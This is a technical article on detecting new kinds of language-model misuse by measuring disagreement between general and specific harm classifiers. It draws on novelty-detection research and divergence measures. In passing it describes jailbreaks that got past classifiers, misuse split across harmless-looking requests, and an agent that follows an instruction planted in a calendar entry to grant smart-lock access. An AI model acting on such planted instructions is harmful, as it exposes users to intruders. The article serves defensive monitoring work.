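# Using disagreement between general and specific harm classifiers to detect new misuse of language models

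## Harm classifiers, jailbreaks and misuse that no category covers

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for harmful content or intent. Companies that offer large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run harm classifiers beside the main model to catch misuse, such as requests for malware or scam letters. A classifier learns from examples, so it works best on kinds of harm that someone has already described and collected. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observed in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that malicious users gain from novel strategies, because defenders can identify and prevent familiar ones far more easily. One proposed way to find new kinds of misuse is to compare a general classifier, which scores whether a text is harmful at all, with specific classifiers, which each score a single known harm, and to investigate the texts on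 which they disagree.

### What a harm classifier takes in and returns

A classifier may read the user's prompt, the model's response, both together or a whole conversation. A prompt classifier can stop a request before the main model writes anything, but some responses look harmless unless they are read with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two systems at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The older system scored prompts and responses separately, while the newer "exchange classifier" scores each stretch of a response together with the prompt. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, about half the rate. That ratio is rough because the second count is so small. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers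 believe this had little effect on the comparison.

Other classifiers read more text. The guard model in *CompanionSafe* (2026), made for AI companion apps, reads the dialogue so far and the latest reply. The checks on Fable 5, a Claude model that Anthropic released in 2026, cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

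The output usually starts as a score between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold and lets the text pass if it is below. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for every harm category. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that their classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some guards return three grades instead of two; *SalamahBench* (2026) describes one with the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. Many also name a category. The instructions in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) are typical in telling the guard to write "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, to list the violated categories on the next.

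### Where classifiers sit in a deployed system

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that can run at once. Each is a prompted or specially trained Claude model that monitors for one type of harm while the conversation continues. When one flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. If the company finds a pattern of violations, it can warn the user or close the account.

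Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs less compute checks all traffic and a more demanding one checks only what the first flags. In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag only sends the message to the second classifier.

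OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar design. A fast classifier picks out messages on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats, "if any", a response falls into, and blocks high-risk responses.

Some classifiers run offline, after the fact. Anthropic pairs its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring a request so that a model gives help it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI also includes offline detection among its layers of defence. Searching for misuse that no category covers suits offline classifiers better than real-time ones, because the search can be delayed and doesn't require an immediate decision to block.

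### Error rates, base rates and calibration

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm. In a test on 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary traffic, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Both figures include correct alarms, so they give an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate.

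The false-negative rate is the share of items that should raise an alarm but do not. OpenAI reports that its monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases in its test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, so the false-negative rates were 5.2% and 19.4%. The company built the set from difficult and borderline examples, so the rates on everyday misuse could be quite different.

How useful an alarm is depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is the misuse in question. OpenAI estimated before release that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a million turns would include 86 violations. A classifier with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 77 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless turns, so roughly one alarm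 in fourteen would be genuine. A new misuse pattern will usually be much rarer than harassment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people stop attending to the alarms.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Likewise, about 80% of the items that a calibrated harm classifier scores at 0.8 should be harmful. (Engineers also speak of calibrating a threshold, which only means choosing it to hit a target such as the 0.1% above.) Models are often overconfident, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration hardest on data unlike the training data. New misuse is unlike the training data, so scores that are reliable on familiar traffic may be much less reliable on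 new misuse.

### General and specific classifiers

A general classifier scores whether an input or output is harmful at all, without naming the kind of harm. WildGuard, a model from the research institute Ai2, is one example. According to *TRACE* (2026), it labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is another example. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and the offending words, but no category.

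A specific classifier scores one known kind of harm or attack. It can be a separate model or one output of a larger model. GLiGuard contains both general and specific classifiers, since a single pass over the text yields a safe-or-unsafe label and separate scores for 14 harm categories. OpenAI's fast first-stage classifier is neither kind because it detects a topic, so a pupil's harmless question about cell division can trigger it.

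General and specific classifiers can disagree about a new scam. Suppose a company has specific classifiers for three scams it has met before: messages that steal passwords, fake investments and fake online shops. A user asks for a letter to dog owners from a "national pet registry" that does not exist, warning that their dogs will lose their legal status unless they pay a renewal fee. The letter asks for no password, offers no investment and sells no goods, so all three specific classifiers may give it a low score. A good general classifier should give it a high score because it is plainly an attempt to take money by deception.

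If the company had trained one broad classifier for all fraud, the letter would probably have fallen under it. Whether a harm counts as new therefore depends on how narrowly someone has defined the existing categories.

### New harms and new techniques

The pet registry letter is a new harm, at least for that company. The user asks for it openly, and no category covers it. With a new technique, the user wants something the company already knows about, such as a message that steals passwords, but words or structures the request so that the password classifier no longer recognises it.

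Some developers build the distinction into their tools. GLiGuard scores 11 jailbreak strategies separately from its harm categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) leaves jailbreak detection to a separate line of research with its own categories and models.

Classifiers can miss new attack techniques even for the harms they were built to detect. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that worked across many cybersecurity requests. It found them in every round of testing that OpenAI reports, often within hours, though it had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would.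 New techniques do not always succeed, however. In automated tests on chemical-weapons content, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* remained effective even against attack strategies absent from their training.

A specific classifier misses a new harm simply because nobody trained it to flag that harm. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware or other cyber context as out of scope. Separate classifiers cover some of the out-of-scope topics, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

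General classifiers can also miss cases, especially when each request looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two linked units, associated with Iranian security agencies, that used Claude to build surveillance software. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let many of the programming requests through. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, since "safeguards" may include the model's own refusals, and Anthropic's policy already banned such surveillance. But it does show that safeguards can miss a known harm when it is spread across several requests.

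Developers can address a new technique by training an existing classifier on new examples, but a new harm first requires a policy decision, and then perhaps a new category and classifier.

### Why developers use specific classifiers, and why gaps remain

Even if a general classifier covers every harm in principle, a single "unsafe" label is too coarse for companies that want to treat different harms differently. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5 aim to block all work on ransomware, allow routine debugging and block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) until the company can better limit access to people it trusts.

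Classifiers for different harms also need different blocking thresholds. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that missing a harmful one could be catastrophic. It later rewrote that classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests, according to its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A separate classifier lets a company make such a change in one area without changing the others.

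The response also depends on the category. A blocked biology request to Fable 5 may go to Opus 5, while a blocked cybersecurity request may go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the areas where its false-positive rates are lowest, which do not include cybersecurity.

Each specific classifier is precise, but it covers only what its makers specified. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that when a guard learns from machine-generated examples, the list of categories determines which examples the generator produces, so how detailed the list is limits the guard's coverage. Longer lists help, but even the 996 labels of *Opir* (2026) include a group for "other or uncertain".

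Live systems can also block content without naming a harm. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the institute's testing software, says that a refusal by the classifiers on Claude 5 models normally carries a category such as "cyber" or "bio", but that the field may be empty when the refusal matches no named category. An empty field is far from proof of new misuse, since a false alarm could also produce one.

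### The proposal and its conditions

The proposed method runs a general harm classifier and a set of specific ones on the same traffic, and raises an alarm when the general classifier accepts an item as harmful but every specific classifier below it rejects the item. This disagreement is called incongruence, a term from 2008 work on vision and speech. Incongruent items are candidates for a new misuse pattern, meaning a recurring kind of misuse, new in its harm or its technique, that no specific classifier was trained on. No published study appears to have tested exactly this method on language-model traffic, so much of the evidence for and against it comes by analogy from related problems.

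The method works only if the general classifier flags the new case as harmful. That is far from certain, because it too was trained on past examples. If it has in effect learned only the known categories, it will miss the same cases as the specific classifiers, and there will be no disagreement to detect.

Disagreement also requires the specific classifiers to reject the case. A very broad one, such as Fable 5's original biology classifier, may flag a new harm merely because the topic is close, and the case is then counted as a known harm. Software can also hide the disagreement. When none of GLiGuard's category scores reaches 0.5, the program assigns the highest-scoring label anyway. That label may be "benign", but it may also be a harm for which the evidence is weak, so an item that fits no category can still be assigned one.

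Finally, someone must review the cases where the classifiers disagree. In a cascade designed for blocking, a response that matches nothing on the threat list goes through, and unless the system keeps a record, nobody learns about it. Even with a record, a reviewer cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the cause is a new harm, a new technique or an ordinary mistake by one of the classifiers. Anthropic already employs investigators who work out what a suspicious user was doing and use their findings to change classifiers and policies. An incongruence alarm would give such investigators another source of leads.

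## How disagreement between a general and a specific classifier is defined and scored

Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues (2008) formally defined incongruence in *Beyond Novelty Detection*. Most earlier novelty detection methods modeled the known classes and treated anything far from all of them as new. Weinshall and colleagues instead looked for incongruent items. Their main example is a picture that a general classifier accepts as a dog but the classifiers for all known breeds reject, which suggests a breed new to the system.

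### Class membership and part membership

The definition needs a rule for deciding which of two labels is more general. This rule is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of labels and leaves others unranked. In a ranked pair, the lower label is more specific because it covers fewer things. "Beagle" ranks below "dog" because every beagle is a dog, but neither "beagle" nor "collie" ranks below the other.

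Weinshall and colleagues apply this order to two kinds of hierarchy. In a class-membership hierarchy, anything with the general label also has one of the labels below it. In their small example, a dog is an Afghan, a beagle or a collie. In a part-membership hierarchy, the whole requires all of its parts, so a dog has a head, legs and a tail. Although legs are part of a dog, "legs" is the more general label and "dog" the more specific one, because many things with legs are not dogs.

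Lists of harms are mostly organized as broad categories divided into narrower ones. Fraud, for example, includes messages that steal passwords, fake investments and fake online shops. But some harms also have typical parts. A message that steals passwords often combines a false sender, an urgent pretext and a link to a copied login page, each of which also appears in other kinds of message.

### The definition

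For the concept "dog", Weinshall and colleagues train a direct model, Q, on pictures labelled only "dog" or "not dog". They then compute a second estimate, Qs, from separate models of the breeds:

Qs(dog) = Q(Afghan) + Q(beagle) + Q(collie)

Q and Qs both estimate the probability that the picture shows a dog, so they should normally be about equal. The picture is incongruent if Q is much greater than Qs. A picture of a pointer could be incongruent if the training pictures included no pointers.

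In the part-membership hierarchy, the second estimate comes from the parts:

Qg(dog) = Q(head) × Q(legs) × Q(tail)

Here the picture is incongruent if Qg is much greater than Q. For example, if each part scores 0.9, Qg is about 0.73, and a direct score Q of 0.1 for "dog" would be surprising. Weinshall and colleagues suggest that a donkey with a cat's tail might produce such a result.

The method for finding new misuse uses the class-membership form. Q is the score from the general harm classifier, and Qs combines the scores from the specific classifiers. The definition does not specify how far Q must exceed Qs, so whoever builds the detector has to choose a threshold.

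It also assumes that all the models learn from the same data with different labels. This assumption fails if a company buys a general classifier from one developer and specific classifiers from another. The classifiers may then disagree only because their developers collected different examples or defined "harmful" differently.

Q also must not be computed from the specific scores. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) measures harm with OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text in 13 categories, and uses the highest score as the overall score. This works well for finding a response's worst category, but the overall score can never be high when every category score is low. The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* has the same limitation because it labels a text safe whenever all seven of its category scores fall below their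 thresholds.

*Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model from IBM that comes closer to what the method needs. By default, the model checks for harmful content in general. Users can also configure it to check for particular risks, such as violence or jailbreaking, and set a probability threshold for each. A company could run the general check and several specific checks on the same text and compare the results, although checks that share a model may miss the same harms.

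### The four possible results

Two levels of classifier give four possible combinations of "accept" and "reject". The third column below gives the explanations that Weinshall and colleagues propose, and the last column applies them to harm detection.

| General classifier | Specific classifiers | Explanation in the 2008 paper | Likely meaning in harm detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | All reject | Noise, or a totally new concept | Usually harmless traffic, occasionally a harm that no classifier recognises |
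| Accept | All reject | Incongruent concept | Possible new misuse pattern, or an error by one of the classifiers |
| Reject | At least one accepts | The models are wrong, because the result contradicts the partial order | False alarm by a specific classifier, or a miss by the general one |
| Accept | At least one accepts | Known concept | Known kind of harm |

Rejection by every classifier is a weak sign of novelty because it shows only what the item is not. Weinshall and colleagues point out that such items are often pure noise and need no attention. The problem is worse in harm detection, where nearly all traffic is harmless and every classifier should reject it. Suppose a million messages include 50 cases of a new misuse pattern. The general classifier accepts 40 of them and, by mistake, 1,000 harmless messages, while the specific classifiers reject all of these. A reviewer of these incongruent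 messages would find one new case in every 26. The other 10 cases would make up about one in 100,000 of the messages that every classifier rejects.

Specific classifiers can also be unreliable on unfamiliar items. Kittler, Christmas and colleagues explain in *Domain anomaly detection in machine perception* that a classifier trained to separate known classes always has a most probable class, even for an item unlike anything in its training data, and may report that class with high confidence. Low scores from several such classifiers therefore don't reliably measure how unusual an item is, and a new item can get a high score by accident.

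If everything in a specific classifier's category is harmful, as with messages that steal passwords, then at least one classifier should be wrong when the specific one accepts an item and the general one rejects it. For example, a lesson on how to recognise such messages could set off the password classifier. An "accept" from Fable 5's original, very broad biology classifier did not imply harm, so a general classifier could correctly reject many of the queries it accepted.

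Acceptance at both levels usually means a known harm, unless a broad specific classifier has accepted a new one.

### The speech experiment

Weinshall and colleagues tested the part-membership form on words missing from a speech recogniser's vocabulary. Their test set was 2.5 hours of speech from the Wall Street Journal corpus, a collection of newspaper text read aloud, and they restricted the vocabulary to the 4,968 most frequent words. Such a recogniser can output only words in its vocabulary, so it replaces any other word with ones that sound similar. In an example from *Out-of-vocabulary word detection and beyond* (Kombrink, Hannemann and Burget, 2010), "sort of a blueish medium" became "sort of evolution you".

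To find these substitutions, the researchers ran a second recogniser that had no vocabulary and identified individual speech sounds from short stretches of audio. The two recognisers usually agree about the sounds in a known word. An unknown word is also made of familiar sounds, but the sounds that the second recogniser identifies often do not fit the word that the first one chose.

The best version passed the outputs of both recognisers to a neural network, which estimated whether each moment of speech belonged to an unknown word. Its equal error rate was about 11%, meaning that at one threshold it missed about 11% of unknown words and falsely flagged about 11% of other words. The result shows that comparing the recognisers provides useful information, but an 11% false-positive rate would be far too high for monitoring a language model, because a million harmless messages would produce 110,000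 alarms.

*Posterior-based Out of Vocabulary Word Detection in Telephone Speech* (Kombrink, Burget and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up by an overlapping group, found a weakness in the test data. The recogniser rarely made mistakes on known words in the newspaper recordings. Unknown words took up 13.5% of the time and misrecognised known words only 3.6%, so a detector could do well by flagging any recognition error. In telephone recordings, the proportions were 8.6% and 20.6%, so the detector had to distinguish unknown words from misrecognised known ones.

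On the telephone calls, the equal error rate rose to 27.6%. Kombrink and colleagues then gave the neural network separate outputs for unknown words and misrecognised known words, which reduced the rate to 21.7%. Both rates were lower than the 35.1% from an uncertainty measure that used only the word recogniser. That measure was the best of its type in *Combination of strongly and weakly constrained recognizers for reliable detection of OOVs* (Burget, Schwarz and colleagues, 2008). On newspaper speech, it gave 18.6%, against 11.4% for the improved network, so comparing two recognisers worked better than measuring the uncertainty of one in both settings.

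The general and specific models can disagree even when nothing new is present. In speech recognition, this happens when a known word is misrecognised. In harm detection, it happens when the specific classifier for a known harm misses it. The telephone results suggest that a harm detector should learn to distinguish these misses from new misuse.

A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still miss most of the unknown cases. When the network chose the single most probable explanation for each word in the telephone calls, it falsely flagged only 1.2% of words as unknown but missed 79% of the unknown ones.

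The network learned from labelled examples of unknown words, which Kombrink and colleagues created by deleting words from the dictionary. A harm detector may lack such examples, but a company could create similar ones by withholding one known category of harm at a time, training the remaining specific classifiers without it, and training the detector on the resulting disagreement. It is uncertain whether a detector trained this way would recognise truly new misuse. Even in speech, a network trained on newspaper recordings did worse on telephone calls than one trained on calls, with an equal error rate of 25.8% instead of 21.7%.

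### The speaker experiment

Weinshall and colleagues tested the class-membership form on recordings of 17 people. A wearable device with panoramic cameras and microphones captured them as they walked towards it and read the same text aloud. The researchers chose six as a trusted group and treated the other 11 as unknown. "Face" and "speech" were the general categories, and the individual people were the sub-classes.

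Their first attempt followed the definition literally. They trained a one-class classifier for each known sub-class, using only examples of that sub-class, to decide whether an item belonged to it. An item counted as new if every classifier rejected it. The results were "mediocre". They then trained classifiers to distinguish between pairs of trusted people. These classifiers voted on which trusted person each recording most resembled, and the system treated a narrow win as a sign of an unknown person.

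The second method did substantially better than one-class classifiers on both sound and images, and better still when it combined sound with images. Weinshall and colleagues report this as curves rather than a single error rate. For harm detection, the result suggests that specific classifiers should learn to distinguish each harm from other harms as well as from ordinary traffic.

The experiment was small and hardly tested the general classifiers. Every recording contained a real person speaking, so these classifiers only had to accept ordinary faces and voices. New misuse may differ from old misuse much more than one person's face differs from another's.

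Experiments on object recognition made the general classifier's task harder. Zweig, Eshar and Weinshall (2009), in *Identification of Novel Classes in Object Class Recognition*, trained a system without one class, such as a type of motorbike, and tested it on known classes, the missing class and unrelated images. They report that the system marked images of the missing class as new and that its general classifier rejected noisy and unrelated images. Weinshall, Zweig and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond novelty detection*, extended the framework to new sounds, new patterns of motion in video and scenes in which sound and image conflict.

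### Later work on images

Later researchers developed the idea into hierarchical novelty detection, where the goal is also to identify where a new item belongs in the hierarchy. The system in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) labels a new object with its closest known superclass. In harm detection, an alarm marked "new kind of fraud" would be more useful than one marked "harmful, kind unknown", because the company would know which specialist should look at it.

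*Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) used a "hierarchical consistency" score to look for new types of defect in images of hot-rolled steel. In tests that left out one defect class at a time, hierarchical labels improved detection of the missing class.

Training a model to find new classes can make it worse at recognising the old ones. In *Arbor* (2026), tests on images of cars, birds, aircraft and other objects showed that ordinary classifiers kept their accuracy on known classes but found few new ones, while hierarchical novelty detectors found more new classes but lost accuracy on known ones. *Arbor* proposes adding an extra class under each superclass that contains new types, to cover any type without a label. In its own tests, this came close to the better of the two approaches on every measure. A company that leaves its specific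 harm classifiers unchanged and only compares their scores with those of a general one avoids the loss of accuracy, but gives up any benefit from training the levels together.

### Turning disagreement into a score

To raise alarms automatically, a system needs a disagreement score, a number computed from two or more classifiers' outputs that it can compare with a threshold. Suppose the general classifier gives the pet registry letter a score of 0.92. The specific classifiers give it 0.05 for stealing passwords, 0.04 for fake investments and 0.02 for fake shops. Adding the specific scores gives a Qs of 0.11. (Simple addition assumes that the categories do not overlap.)

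The simplest disagreement score is the difference, Q − Qs, which is 0.81 for the letter. Another is the ratio, Q/Qs, which is about 8.4.

The ratio can be misleading when both scores are low. If a harmless recipe gets 0.04 from the general classifier and a total of 0.004 from the specific ones, its ratio is 10, higher than the letter's, even though every classifier gives it a low score. The difference between the two scores is only 0.036. A system that uses the ratio should also require a high general score.

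The difference also has a weakness, because it can be the same for quite different items. A general score of 0.95 with a specific total of 0.45 gives a difference of 0.50, and so does 0.55 with 0.05. The first item may well be a known harm, since its specific total is fairly high. The second has a very low specific total, but its general score of 0.55 leaves it unclear whether the item is harmful at all. The ratio of the general score to the specific total distinguishes them, at about 2.1 for the first item and 11 for the second.

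### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities differs from another, and Weinshall and colleagues used it as one of their scores in the speech experiment. For lists with probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ, it is

D = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ / bᵢ)

For the pet registry letter, the general classifier gives probabilities of 0.92 for "harmful" and 0.08 for "not harmful", while the specific classifiers together give 0.11 and 0.89. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 1.76 with the general classifier's probabilities first and about 1.91 with the order reversed.

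In *Delta divergence*, Kittler and Zor (2016) criticise this dependence on order because disagreement between two classifiers should be the same whichever comes first. They also object that the measure has no upper limit, which makes a threshold hard to choose, and that it depends on the size of the probabilities as well as the gap between them. Their main objection is that unlikely classes can dominate the result, a problem they call clutter.

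Differences between very small probabilities can make the divergence larger for two classifiers that reach the same verdict than for two that don't. Suppose two classifiers each give a message a 0.90 probability of being fraud. One divides the remaining 0.10 into 0.0999 for malware and 0.0001 for harassment, and the other does the opposite. The divergence is about 0.69, even though both classifiers label the message as fraud with the same confidence. Now suppose one classifier gives 0.55 for fraud, 0.35 for malware and 0.10 for harassment, while the other swaps the figures for fraud and malware. Their verdicts differ, but the divergence is only about 0.09. A threshold between the two values would flag the first pair and miss the second.

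A single unlikely class can make the divergence infinite. Kittler and colleagues had already pointed out that this happens when one classifier gives a class zero probability and the other gives it a nonzero probability.

Kittler and Zor examined the problem by generating a million pairs of random probability lists, with three classes and with six. The divergence could be very large even when both lists gave the leading class the same probability, and the problem grew with the number of classes. This matters for harm detection because a classifier may have dozens of categories, most of them irrelevant to any given message.

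They also claim, wrongly, that the divergence can be close to zero when the two classifiers differ completely on the leading class. By Pinsker's inequality, a gap of d in the probability of any class forces the divergence to be at least 2d². Clutter therefore cannot hide a large gap completely, although a single threshold can still miss one if it is set high to avoid false alarms.

### Delta divergence

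Kittler and Zor's alternative, delta divergence, compares the two classifiers' probabilities for at most three outcomes: the first classifier's most probable class, the second classifier's most probable class, and all other classes combined. It adds up the absolute differences in probability over these outcomes and halves the total. The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the order of the classifiers.

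If both classifiers favour the same class, delta divergence is the difference between the probabilities they give it. In the made-up example above, the pair that agrees on fraud scores 0, because delta divergence merges malware and harassment into a single remainder, which is 0.10 for both classifiers. The pair with different verdicts scores 0.20, so delta divergence ranks the two pairs correctly.

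The evidence for delta divergence is mathematical and simulated. Kittler and Zor did not test whether it finds more new classes in the output of real classifiers, and random probability lists may be more cluttered than real ones. They also acknowledge that a simpler measure from their earlier work is affected even less by clutter. Delta divergence's advantage over that measure is its firmer basis in information theory.

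When there are only two outcomes, such as "harmful" and "not harmful", delta divergence is the absolute difference between the two scores. For the pet registry letter it is 0.81, the same as Q − Qs. A general-versus-specific detector can therefore use subtraction, with no clutter to remove, if it first combines the specific scores into one. Clutter matters again when two classifiers at the same level each spread their probabilities over a long list of harms.

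The detector should keep the sign of the difference, because only a large positive value of Q − Qs suggests new misuse. An absolute difference of 0.81 could mean that the general classifier accepts the item and the specific ones reject it, or the reverse.

### Miscalibration as another explanation

A badly calibrated specific classifier can lead to the same scores as the pet registry letter even when the misuse is not new. Suppose a user asks for an ordinary message that steals passwords, but in a language that was rare in the password classifier's training data. The general classifier again gives 0.92 and the specific classifiers give 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, so the difference is 0.81 and the ratio is about 8.4.

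Suppose also that 85% of the messages in this language that the password classifier scores at 0.05 are attempts to steal passwords. A well-calibrated classifier would have scored them at 0.85. The specific total would then be 0.91, the difference 0.01 and the ratio about 1.01, so there would be no alarm. The original disagreement came almost entirely from the password classifier's low score on a harm it was supposed to detect.

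Ordinary calibration tests can miss this problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses expected calibration error, which groups a classifier's answers by confidence and measures the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. The gaps are then averaged, with larger groups given more weight. If 1% of a classifier's answers are off by 0.80 and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is only about 0.008. A detector that looks for disagreement would still flag that 1% repeatedly.

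Scores from guard models built from language models are also hard to compare, because these models output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a probability for each class. Developers can derive a probability from the likelihood the model assigns to each word, but 0.3 from one model may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Subtracting one score from the other only makes sense if both are on the same scale, which developers can achieve by adjusting each classifier on labelled examples.

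The general classifier can also be wrong. *STAR-1* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort supposedly harmful instructions into eight safety categories, and put those that fitted none of them under "Other". That group existed mainly because the initial 41,000 instructions included harmless requests and borderline ones, such as political questions that countries treat differently. The study did not compare classifier scores or look for new harms, so it only indirectly suggests that many items labelled harmful in general but rejected by every category will be labelling mistakes or matters of dispute.

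Kittler and colleagues, writing about machine perception, similarly treat incongruence as a sign of a possible anomaly whose cause needs further analysis. Besides real novelty, the possible causes they list include noise, ambiguous data and gradual changes in the data. They recommend measuring data quality separately and switching the alarm off when the data are ambiguous. For text, a comparable check might look for garbled input or languages that a classifier handles badly.

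A company can also test for miscalibration directly. For example, if a batch of alarms comes from messages in one language, the company can run the password classifier on known attempts to steal passwords in that language. If the classifier gives those low scores too, the alarms may reflect a gap in its training rather than a new kind of misuse.

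## Arranging harm categories that overlap

Adding up the specific scores, as in the pet registry example, assumes that no message belongs to two categories, but many harmful requests do. Suppose a user asks for a letter telling a neighbour that people of his religion should leave the street before their houses burn. The letter is harassment because it targets one person, hate because it attacks his religion, and a threat because it hints at arson. How a company arranges such categories and combines their scores may determine whether a new kind of misuse raises an alarm.

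### How often harms overlap

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets under a single list of 15 harm categories. Of the 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35%) belonged to at least two categories. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to read a calendar entry. The entry contains a planted instruction to give another person permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent starts to carry it out. The conversation counts as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

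The 35% depends partly on how the researchers chose the categories. They merged ones that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which lowered the figure, but they also included one as broad as "non-violent unethical behaviour", which raised it. The figure also comes from a curated benchmark, so it may be different for ordinary traffic.

One developer's category can also overlap with two of another's. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) match other companies' categories to the six in their own classifier, which the Singapore government uses. OpenAI's "hate/threatening" corresponds to both hate and violence, and "child sexual exploitation", from Meta's Llama Guard, to both sexual content and misconduct.

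Some training sets leave out some of the examples that fit more than one category. For *EXPGUARD*, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three language models each label every example with one of 13 harms or as "unharmful". They kept an example only if at least two of the labels matched. If the three models labelled a prompt as violence, harassment and hate speech, it was discarded, even though all three had labelled it harmful. The filter removed 4.8% of the examples generated for the three fields. The letter to the neighbour could easily fail such a test, and so could a new harm that fits none of the 13 categories.

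### Trees, graphs and flat lists

In a tree, every category has only one parent, so "threats against religious groups" must go under either hate or violence, although it belongs under both. A directed acyclic graph solves this by letting a category have several parents, as long as no chain of parents leads back to the category itself. A flat list puts every category directly below a single "unsafe" label and lets a message have as many categories as apply.

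The flat list is the easiest to build, and it handles the letter to the neighbour well because all three classifiers can accept it. However, a known harm can hide a new one. If the pet registry letter also threatens to poison the dog, the threat classifier accepts it and the letter counts as a known harm, even though no category covers fake registry fees.

The data from Mo and colleagues suggest that this could happen often. The 5,776 overlapping conversations have at least 11,552 category labels, and the other unsafe conversations have 10,647, so at least 52% of all labels are on conversations with more than one label. If a developer deleted a category picked at random in proportion to its size, on average at least 52% of its conversations would still belong to another category. The remaining specific classifiers, even if perfect, would then treat those conversations as known harms. The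 share for truly new misuse could be much lower or higher, but a detector with only one comparison at the top is likely to miss some of it.

Trees and graphs allow comparisons below the top level. A company could train a general fraud classifier and compare it with the three scam classifiers below it. The letter that threatens the dog would still raise an alarm, because the fraud classifier accepts it and the scam classifiers reject it. The threat score doesn't affect this comparison, since threats are not a kind of fraud. The reviewer would also know from the alarm that the new harm is a fraud.

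Each extra comparison needs its own training data and adds its own false alarms. If five such classifiers each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless messages, a million harmless messages would produce 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The company would still need the top-level comparison for harms that fall outside every branch.

Putting an overlapping category under only one branch of a tree can create false incongruence. If the company files religious threats only under hate, the general violence classifier may rightly accept the letter to the neighbour while every classifier below it rejects the letter. The letter then looks like a new kind of violence, even though the hate branch already covers it.

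A graph avoids that mistake but can count one score twice. Suppose "threats against religious groups" scores 0.8 and every other category scores 0. Adding scores up the graph gives 0.8 for hate, 0.8 for violence and 1.6 for "harmful". A new kind of hateful threat could also raise separate alarms under hate and violence, which the system should merge before a reviewer sees them.

### Combining overlapping scores

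There are three simple ways to combine specific scores into Qs, the total that the detector compares with the general score. It can add them, take the highest, or use a formula called noisy-or:

Qs = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

Noisy-or gives the probability that the message belongs to at least one category if category memberships are independent. In both cases in the table below, the general classifier scores the message 0.9. The first case has specific scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and the second has ten specific scores of 0.08 each. The gap is the general score minus Qs.

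| Rule | Qs for 0.7 and 0.6 | Gap | Qs for ten scores of 0.08 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.30 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Noisy-or | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

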